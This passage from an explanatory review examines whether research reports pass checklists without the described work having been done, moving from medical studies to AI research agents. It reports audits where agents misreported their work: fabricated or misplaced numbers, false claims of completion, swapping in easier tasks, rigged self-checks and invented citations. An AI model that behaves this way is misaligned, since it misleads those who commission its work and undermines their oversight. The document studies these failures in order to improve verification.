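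Depression was the most popular condition. Twenty-eight papers each reported a statistically significant link between depression and something else, such as vitamin C, muscle mass or cadmium in the blood. Suchak and colleagues treated these as one set of 28 tests and applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results that count as significant. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and then adjusts each one:

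adjusted p = p × 28 × 3.93 ÷ rank

The factor of 3.93 is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/28, which allows for tests that depend on one another. Muscle mass had a p-value of 0.008, below the usual threshold of 0.05, and tied for 14th and 15th place. At rank 15 its adjusted value is 0.059, so it no longer counts as significant. Only 13 of the 28 links remained significant after the correction.

This correction is debatable. Separate research teams don't normally correct for one another's tests, and a link that loses significance may still be real. On the other hand, the correction would be harsher if it included the other links with depression that researchers tested but never published, and nobody knows how many there are. Authors also had some freedom in choosing their data. Of 14 papers on one index of inflammation, ten used only some of the available survey years.

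In *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025) identified 411 NHANES papers that repeated an analysis in another paper with at most minor variations. A reader of any one of these papers can't see the others, which is much of the problem. Three of the 411 reported that people with low vitamin D are more often depressed. A more thorough analysis of the same survey found that the link disappeared after adjustment for diet quality and access to food. The three simpler papers had 30 citations between them, while the thorough one had two.

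Mendelian randomisation, which uses genetic variants to study causes, has had a similar boom. People inherit variants more or less at random, so if a variant raises vitamin D, researchers can compare rates of a disease in people with and without it, somewhat as they would compare the groups in a trial. The comparison works only if three assumptions hold: the variant affects vitamin D, nothing else explains both the variant and the disease, and the variant affects the disease only through vitamin D. Public genetic databases and free software now let people run such an analysis in minutes.

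Even a correct analysis may not be worth running. *The proliferation of derivative and redundant studies in endocrinology* describes whether vitamin D strengthens bones as a good question for Mendelian randomization, because people with more vitamin D also tend to get more sun and exercise, and the genetic studies found no evidence of an effect. It considers whether premature menopause causes osteoporosis a poor question, because nobody doubts that it does. *Addressing the credibility crisis in Mendelian randomization* warns that even a "technically flawless" paper may be meaningless if it fails on such basic points.

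### Whether the formulaic papers followed a guideline

A formulaic paper could satisfy a reporting guideline in full, since authors can describe a pointless analysis as completely as a useful one. But the evidence doesn't show that most of these papers did, because Suchak and colleagues didn't record whether the 341 papers claimed to follow STROBE, the guideline for observational studies, or met it. Some NHANES papers do claim to follow it. *Prevalence and Factors Associated With Severe Obesity Among U.S. Adults* includes a supplementary table to show that it did, and *Screening for Periodontitis Using Blood Biomarkers and Demographic Data* includes a sentence stating that it did. Nobody has identified either paper as formulaic, and two papers can't show how common the claim is.

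Mendelian randomisation papers have their own reporting guideline, STROBE-MR, but their reporting has generally been poor. *Reporting and methodological quality of studies that use Mendelian randomisation* covers 116 papers based on UK Biobank, a large British health database. Their reporting was 55% complete on average, and only 13% fully and correctly stated the three core assumptions. In *Investigating the transparency of reporting in two-sample summary data Mendelian randomization studies*, the average paper omitted 48% of the items. Both reviews appeared within about a year of STROBE-MR, so most of the papers they covered were probably written before it was available.

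Hemani, Stender and colleagues (2025), in *The rapid growth in Mendelian randomization studies*, looked through about a hundred of the latest papers and judged the large majority to be of low quality. Failure to use STROBE-MR was among the common faults, though they give no count. So for now, comparing a completed checklist with the paper would catch many of these low-quality studies. Hemani and colleagues make this point about their own journal, the *European Journal of Epidemiology*, which won't review a Mendelian randomisation paper without a completed STROBE-MR checklist, though they accept that authors can game the requirement.

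If authors learn to satisfy the checklist, some reviewers will have difficulty noticing. *Causal factors for migraine in Mendelian randomization studies*, a systematic review, uses STROBE-MR scores to rate risk of bias as high below 80%, medium from 80% to 90%, and low above 90%. *Associations between lipoproteins and risk of ischemic stroke* uses the same guideline to grade quality, with thresholds of 75% and 85%. A study that scored 78% would be at high risk of bias in the first review and of moderate quality in the second. In both reviews, a complete report of a pointless analysis would get the top grade.

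It is harder to write a checklist for judging a study's research question. The *Journal of Global Health* has tried, with a 2025 guideline that asks authors who use open data to explain five aspects of their analysis. Katanoda and Goto (2026), in *Beyond “Epidemiological Alchemy” in the Era of Open Data and Generative AI*, doubt that this will work for long, because AI can write the explanations too. According to Ide and Nakayama (2026), in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny*, the publishers PLOS and Frontiers no longer consider studies based on NHANES alone. This excludes good studies as well as bad ones, and authors can switch to other data. Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, found a surge in papers using nine health datasets, including NHANES. Researchers published 23,005 such papers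 in 2025, about twice as many as expected from earlier trends. These counts don't measure quality, and some of the extra papers may be good.

### What a registration number shows

The 2025 edition of CONSORT has a new section on open science. Item 2 requires "Name of trial registry, identifying number (with URL) and date of registration". Under Item 3, a report must state where readers can find the protocol and the statistical analysis plan. Under Item 4, which is new, it must state where and how they can get individual participant data and the analysis code. These items direct readers to records that could reveal a switched outcome or copied patient data, but they are much less help in detecting a weak design or a research question not worth asking.

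A rater can score all three items without opening any of the records. Suppose the clinic's report gives a registry, a number and a date, and the rater marks item 2 as covered. This is a presence check, which shows only that the report contains a statement on the item. The rater would give the same mark if the number belonged to another trial, if the entry named a different main outcome from the paper, or if the clinic had registered "improvement in headache" with no scale or time point, which almost any result would match.

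A reader who opens the registry entry can do a record check, which compares the report with something made independently of it. The clinic may have changed the entry to match its paper, so the reader needs the last version from before the trial began. Goldacre and colleagues found such versions in the registry's archive.

The trials that Bramley and colleagues examined show how little the fact of registration can reveal.

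| | Problematic trials (35) | Other trials (174) |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 33 (94%) | 162 (93%) |
| Primary outcome matched the registry | 24 (69%) | 142 (82%) |
| Manuscript offered data, openly or on request | 10 (29%) | 24 (14%) |

Problematic trials were as likely as the others to be registered. Comparing the registered outcomes with those in the manuscript showed a small difference between the two groups, but it could be due to chance (P = 0.11). For 197 of the 209 trials, the registered analysis was too vague to compare with the manuscript.

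Offers to share data were, if anything, more common among the problematic trials, though the numbers are small. An offer is also untested until somebody requests the data. Hopewell and colleagues encourage authors to acknowledge what they did not do, so stating that "the data are not available" would presumably satisfy item 4.

### Tools for judging trustworthiness

Researchers have also developed tools for deciding whether a trial is genuine enough to use, including TRACT and INSPECT-SR, which is designed for people writing systematic reviews. Reviewers can use these tools to check whether the trial took place as described, which they largely take for granted when using risk-of-bias tools.

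Excluding questionable trials can change a review's conclusions. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* describes a test of a screening tool from Cochrane's pregnancy and childbirth group. Assessors applied it to 374 trials in 18 Cochrane reviews and judged that 95 (25%) should be excluded. Excluding them changed 14 of the reviews, six of which then had importantly different conclusions or implications.

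Failing such a test doesn't prove fraud. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values*, a commentary on trials of spine treatments, points out that checks on published data can reveal errors, impossible values or copied material, but that only an investigation can establish their cause. Readers don't need to know the cause to treat a number as unreliable. The review team still has to decide what to do with trials that look odd but may be sound, and excluding too many of them would also distort the result.

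Passing a check is weaker evidence about a study's quality than failing one. Reviewers usually have only the published paper and public records, whereas the journal had obtained the individual patient data for all 35 of the problematic trials at *Anaesthesia*.

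## What the evidence implies for research reports written by AI agents

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from people reporting on medical studies. It carries over to AI agents by an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone who scores a report against a list of required elements looks for statements in its text.
2. An author can write those statements without doing the work they describe.
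3. So a passing report does not establish that the author did the work.

The conclusion holds whoever the author is, but it leaves open how often a report that passes a checklist describes work that never happened, and how much a pass should raise a reader's confidence. AI agents may differ a lot from human authors on both points.

### Cheap prose and full records

A complete report by a human author is some evidence that the study was done carefully, because the report takes hours to write and the author has to know the details. In Huwiler-Müntener's sample of trials, a high reporting score roughly doubled the odds that a trial had used an intention-to-treat analysis. An AI agent can write a complete methods section in a minute, regardless of how it did the study. If careful and careless runs of an agent both pass a checklist 95% of the time, a pass doesn't change the odds that a run was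 careful.

The checklist can make this worse if a developer trains an agent to satisfy it, or if a user tells the agent to keep revising until an automatic checker passes the report. In the NeurIPS experiment, GPT-4o made up computer hardware under instructions of this kind. The checker may also wrongly pass a report, because language models often mark missing items as present, as Kataoka and colleagues found for PRISMA.

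AI agents differ most from human authors in how fully their work can be recorded. In the migraine trial, nobody wrote down what the nurse did with the list in her desk. The software an agent works through can save a timestamped copy of every search, file access and program. Whoever commissioned the work can then check the report against that log, instead of scoring it from the text alone as people usually do.

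The log has to come from the software that runs the agent, because a summary the agent writes afterwards is just more text by the same author. The log can show that a paper's abstract reached the model, but not that the model judged the abstract sensibly.

### Comparing papers with code and logs

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) measured how much access to logs and code helps an auditor find flaws in research by AI agents. The researchers used projects from Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them. For each of four flaws, such as training a model on the data meant for testing it, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the flaw, and they planted some of the flaws themselves. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to look for the flaws. It was right 51%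 of the time when given only the paper, about the same as guessing, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code.

Even with the logs, the model flagged 30% of the projects that did not have the flaw. If one project in ten had the flaw, only about 22% of its flags would be correct, so a person would still need to check each one.

In some runs of the same experiments, the systems tested their methods on part of the data or on data they had generated themselves, and the papers did not always disclose this. In two runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy on a test in which Luo and colleagues had secretly mislabelled 20% of the answers, which should have limited any legitimate method to about 80%. Both papers would pass a check that only requires accuracy to be reported. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) similarly warns that an AI reviewer that reads only the manuscript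 would have no way to tell if the author had fabricated a whole set of experiments.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger audit with stronger agents, reported in *Into the Unknown*. They asked ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and set the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Each of nine agents then wrote 15 papers, one on each proposed follow-up. The agents received the conditions in advance, had no time limit, and could go back over their work for up to five rounds. A grading agent running on GPT-6 Astra compared each paper with its code and logs.

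Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check, one was complete, and none fully met the scientist's conditions. In 90 papers, the description did not match the code. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 falsely claimed that work had been completed. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine agents, passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers. Six agents never passed it.

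These failure rates come from a strict rule under which a paper failed if it fell short on a single question. GPT-6 Astra's papers satisfied 98% of the integrity questions, and those of the weakest agent, GLM-5.3, satisfied 54%. The rates also depend on the grader. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. It passed 12 on integrity and the original grader had passed six, so both failed most of the sample.

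All nine agents knew the conditions, which included making every number traceable to a log, and they still failed. An agent that knows the checklist can easily write the required sentences, but its code also has to match the paper. Publishing the checklist therefore probably weakens a check for those sentences much more than a check of the paper against the code and logs.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

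Most of the unsupported results were misplaced rather than made up. Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or other numbers that weren't results, and 158 came from the right place in the agent's files. Of the remaining 53 numbers, 47 were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and six were absent. One paper credited its new method with a score of 0.9992 that belonged to the baseline, the existing method it was supposed to improve on. After adjustment for how the team had sampled the numbers, about 81% of the unsupported ones were misplaced.

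An automated record check that only looked for each of the paper's numbers somewhere in the agent's files accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a stricter program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels in the files. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 came from the right source.

The stricter program, however, certified only about 23% of the results, and human annotators could trace most of the numbers it left uncertified. A number that fails this check needs a closer look, but treating it as false would usually be wrong.

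Other audits test different links between a report and its records. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes checks that the references are real and that the method section matches the code. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) reports that some systems also run the code, unlike the NeurIPS checklist assistant, and that one tests whether an agent calculated its results or copied values already stored with the code. These checks can still be shallow. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes an audit that confirmed that the functions and settings named in a report existed in the code, but warns that this does not replace an audit of the claims.

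### Completeness scored apart from quality

*FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated system built by the company Analemma wrote 166 papers on AI in 417 hours, at about $1,120 each. Human volunteers, including two of the system's developers, reviewed 140 of the papers with access to the code, logs and raw results, and flagged integrity problems in 39 (28%). They checked every paper for the same eight kinds of problem, such as invented citations and unverifiable results. The 28% therefore isn't comparable with the 84% failure rate in *Into the Unknown*, where a grading agent answered questions written for each research problem and one bad answer was enough to fail a paper.

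The volunteers also scored presentation, soundness and contribution, each from 1 to 4. Presentation had the highest average, 2.46, against 2.15 for soundness and 2.00 for contribution. But it had the weakest correlation with the overall rating, 0.45, compared with 0.65 for soundness and 0.74 for contribution. No reviewer rated any paper above 6 out of 10, the acceptance threshold. Presentation and adherence to a checklist are different measures, but both depend mainly on the writing.

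*Into the Unknown* allows a more direct comparison because its rubric has one set of questions on the required files and records and another on the scientist's conditions for success. For each set, the table shows how many of each agent's 15 papers satisfied at least 90% of the questions.

| Agent | Required files and records | Scientist's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 3 |
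| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Each of the other four | 0 | 0 |

The agent with the most complete submissions also came closest to the scientists' standard, so completeness is some evidence of quality. But completeness alone would make GPT-5.6 Sol look no better than Claude Opus 4.8, even though three of GPT-5.6 Sol's papers nearly met the scientists' conditions and none of Opus 4.8's did. The counts are small, and although the scientists set the conditions, a language model answered the questions.

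Several tests of agents that write research reports now distinguish coverage from quality. *DEER* (2025) labels each of its 101 scoring items as one or the other. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) has more than 2,500 criteria written by experts and scores explicit requirements separately from reasoning and synthesis. *RubricAtlas* (2026) compares reports with the analyses that experts usually include, but leaves the validity of the arguments out of its score because its rules for judging validity need more testing. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) uses yes-or-no checks for specific requirements and has an expert rate each report from 0 to 3 on five criteria. It then combines the checks and ratings into one score out of 100, so a report can make up for bad reasoning with complete sections.

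### How well agents carry out systematic reviews

The best results come from otto-SR, an AI workflow for the most laborious parts of a systematic review. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* compares it with graduate-level researchers on 32,357 records from five published reviews. Otto-SR kept 96.7% of the studies that belonged in the reviews, compared with 81.7% for the researchers. Both correctly rejected about 98% of the rest. Otto-SR also extracted data from studies correctly 93.1% of the time, compared with 79.7% for the researchers.

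The team then used otto-SR to repeat and update 12 Cochrane reviews. According to a conference abstract of the same title, the work covered 146,276 records and took two days. Otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 found by the original reviewers, and in the typical review it wrongly excluded none. After two people checked the output, the new data made the main result statistically significant in two reviews and no longer significant in one.

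An agent's review may well be better than a human team's. The evidence for this comes from comparing otto-SR's decisions with a reference answer, so it doesn't depend on how completely otto-SR reports its work. It also covers only one workflow on particular tasks. *ReviewPilot* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested another system against expert reviews in epidemiology, and that system's best F1 score for screening was 0.776. Even when a workflow has been validated, a user who relies on it still needs to know that it ran as intended this time.

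A report can also have all the usual parts and still reach a doubtful answer. *AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reviewed whether messages written by language models persuade people better than messages written by humans. The system produced a PRISMA flow diagram, the standard statistical plots, a risk-of-bias assessment and a full record of its decisions. It estimated an advantage for the models of 0.143 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.059 to 0.226). An expert review of the same question had estimated 0.020, which is practically no difference.

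Taherinezhad and colleagues describe this as close agreement because the two estimates differ by less than 0.20, a tolerance that earlier researchers had used. But 0.20 is larger than the effect, so an estimate of zero would also have counted as agreement. The experts' figure also lies outside AutoSynthesis's confidence interval. Some of the gap may be legitimate, since one of the eight studies that AutoSynthesis included came out after the experts had finished searching. But AutoSynthesis found only 28 records in its search, missed two of the experts' seven studies, and included a study that the expert review's lead author judged irrelevant.

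Other systems make record-keeping mistakes that PRISMA is meant to expose. *PARIS* (Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 agents that carry out a review together and pass their work on through saved files. The agents are instructed to recalculate counts from the log of decisions. When Cruz and colleagues audited two finished reviews, they found that the counts had still drifted as work passed between agents, and that some decisions reserved for a person had been delegated or not recorded. By their own assessment, the system fully supports only 8 of the 27 PRISMA items.

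Invented studies seem less common than such slips when the task is tightly constrained. *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry* reports no fabricated study content from three modes of GPT-5. The errors were mostly omissions, wrong inclusions and faulty reasoning. When asked to screen articles, however, the Deep Research mode instead returned its earlier work on the research question.

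There is still little evidence on the quality of published reviews that used AI. In May 2026, Jay, Morgan and colleagues published a plan for studying it, *Evaluating the Methodological Quality of Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Systematic Reviews*.

### One agent's review, checked four ways

Suppose a clinic asks an agent to review the published trials of migraine tablets. The agent reports that it found 1,240 records, removed 310 duplicates and screened the other 930. It also reports that it excluded 850 of those, read the remaining 80 in full, excluded another 62 and included 18. However, the log shows that it opened only 400 records.

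| Check | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Presence check | Does the report give a number for each stage? | Pass |
| Adequacy check | Are the numbers specific and consistent, with reasons for the exclusions? | Pass |
| Record check | Did the agent read the 930 records it reported screening? | Doubtful, because it opened only 400 |
| Judgement of method | Would this search and these criteria find the trials that matter? | Unknown until someone who knows the field has looked |

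Checking adequacy means checking whether a statement gives the reader the information the item is meant to provide, and this includes checking the arithmetic. The numbers here are consistent: 1,240 − 310 = 930, 930 − 850 = 80, and 80 − 62 = 18. But an author could produce consistent numbers without screening any records, by making up the number found, the duplicates and the two sets of exclusions, then getting the other three numbers by subtraction.

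Checking a report's arithmetic catches careless errors. In *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection*, ChatGPT searched for articles on dental implants and reported 13 eligible ones, but its table listed only 11, which anyone could notice by counting the rows. When the researchers asked about the missing two, ChatGPT invented two articles. Looking at the log is therefore a more reliable way to explain a discrepancy than asking the AI that wrote the report.

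For the record check, the clinic first has to find out what "opened" means. Databases often show titles and abstracts in search results, so the agent might have screened all 930 records from the results and opened only the 400 that looked relevant. In that case, the log will contain 930 titles and a decision on each. If the log instead contains any text from only 400 records, the agent never read at least 530 of them, and its claim to have screened 930 is false.

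How much this matters depends on what is in the unread records. The agent included 18 of the 400 records it opened, or 4.5%. At that rate, the 530 it didn't open would contain about 24 more eligible trials, more than the review included. There would be fewer if the agent opened the most promising records first.

It is safer for the clinic to screen all 530 than to have someone read a random 100, because eligible trials are rare and a small sample is weak evidence. Even if 14 of the 530 were eligible, the sample would miss all of them about 5% of the time. A second agent can screen all 530 at little expense.

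*Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules* describes a similar approach in a review of heart-scan studies that used a custom AI agent. A new agent session screened all 1,280 records that the first round had not selected, and flagged 125. Another session, which did not see those decisions, assessed the 125 flagged records and a random 50 of the rejected ones. Both sessions used Claude Opus 5.5, so they may have made some of the same mistakes.

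Even if the migraine agent screened the remaining 530 records and the log matched the report, the review could still be poor. The agent might have searched only one database, or searched for brand names and missed every trial that used the drug's chemical name. The log would record the bad search accurately. A headache specialist might notice at once that a well-known trial was missing, just as the lead author of the expert review on persuasion recognised a study that didn't belong.

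### Deciding whether to accept a report

The evidence supports four practices, some more strongly than others. The list of requirements should be short, and each requirement should be split into questions with definite answers. The person commissioning the work should settle the questions before it starts, and someone other than the author should check the answers.

Independent checking has the best support, including randomised trials. Blanco's specific requests to authors improved reports much more than asking for a checklist or reminding reviewers did. Those trials involved human authors. They also measured only reporting, so they don't show that checking makes a paper true.

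The evidence about agents comes from audits. Lee and colleagues read the working records of 64 agent runs and found that in 58 the agent had checked its own work too leniently. In one of these, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four off its schedule. It then wrote a program to confirm that every experiment was finished, but based it on the same schedule, so the program reported "41/41" runs complete without counting the four it had left out.

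A second language model is a useful checker, but its approval shouldn't be final. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence as their human annotators, and it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, while their strict program accepted seven. Among the claims they held out for testing, 52 passed both checks, and 51 of those were sound. A clinic could accept numbers that pass both checks and have a person look at the rest.

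Blanco spent an average of 87 minutes checking each manuscript. In *Into the Unknown*, grading a paper took about 28 minutes of running time, while producing one took more than 14 hours. Storing and reading the files can be a larger obstacle. Alfaqeeh's program could not process 33 of the 135 submissions, mostly because their files were too big or took too long to search.

The evidence for splitting a checklist item into questions comes from studies of scoring, such as the work on the ARRIVE items, not from trials of agents. For the migraine review, "report the screening process" could become three questions: how many records have abstracts in the log, does each of those records have a decision, and did a program calculate the totals from those decisions? Writing good questions takes experts' time. For the 15 problems in *Into the Unknown*, an AI agent drafted the instructions and grading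 questions, and the scientists then made 112 edits.

The advice to keep the list short is inferred from the effort that checking takes. Blanco's eight items were few enough for one person to check properly, but no trial has compared a short list with a long one. With a short list, an agent may get the checked items right and little else. The original grading in *Into the Unknown* included only two or three questions per paper about where numbers came from, and Claude Opus 5.5 did well on them. Yet the strict program could certify only 14% of the numbers in that agent's papers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis about the agent, because they had not labelled enough of its numbers by hand. A sensible precaution is to also check a few numbers chosen at random after the report arrives, so that the agent can't know in advance which ones will be checked.

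The case for settling the questions in advance also rests mainly on inference. Lee and colleagues gave every agent the conditions beforehand, so they had no comparison group. But in 21 of the 64 runs they examined, the agent had replaced the required work with something smaller or easier, and such a change is hard to notice unless somebody wrote down the original requirement. Settling the questions in advance does take away some flexibility. An agent may have a good reason to change the plan, and it should then report the change, as CONSORT requires of people.

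Logging has to be on from the start, because nobody can reconstruct a log afterwards. Otherwise, lateness matters less for an agent's review than for a trial, because the clinic can still tell the agent to read the other 530 records.
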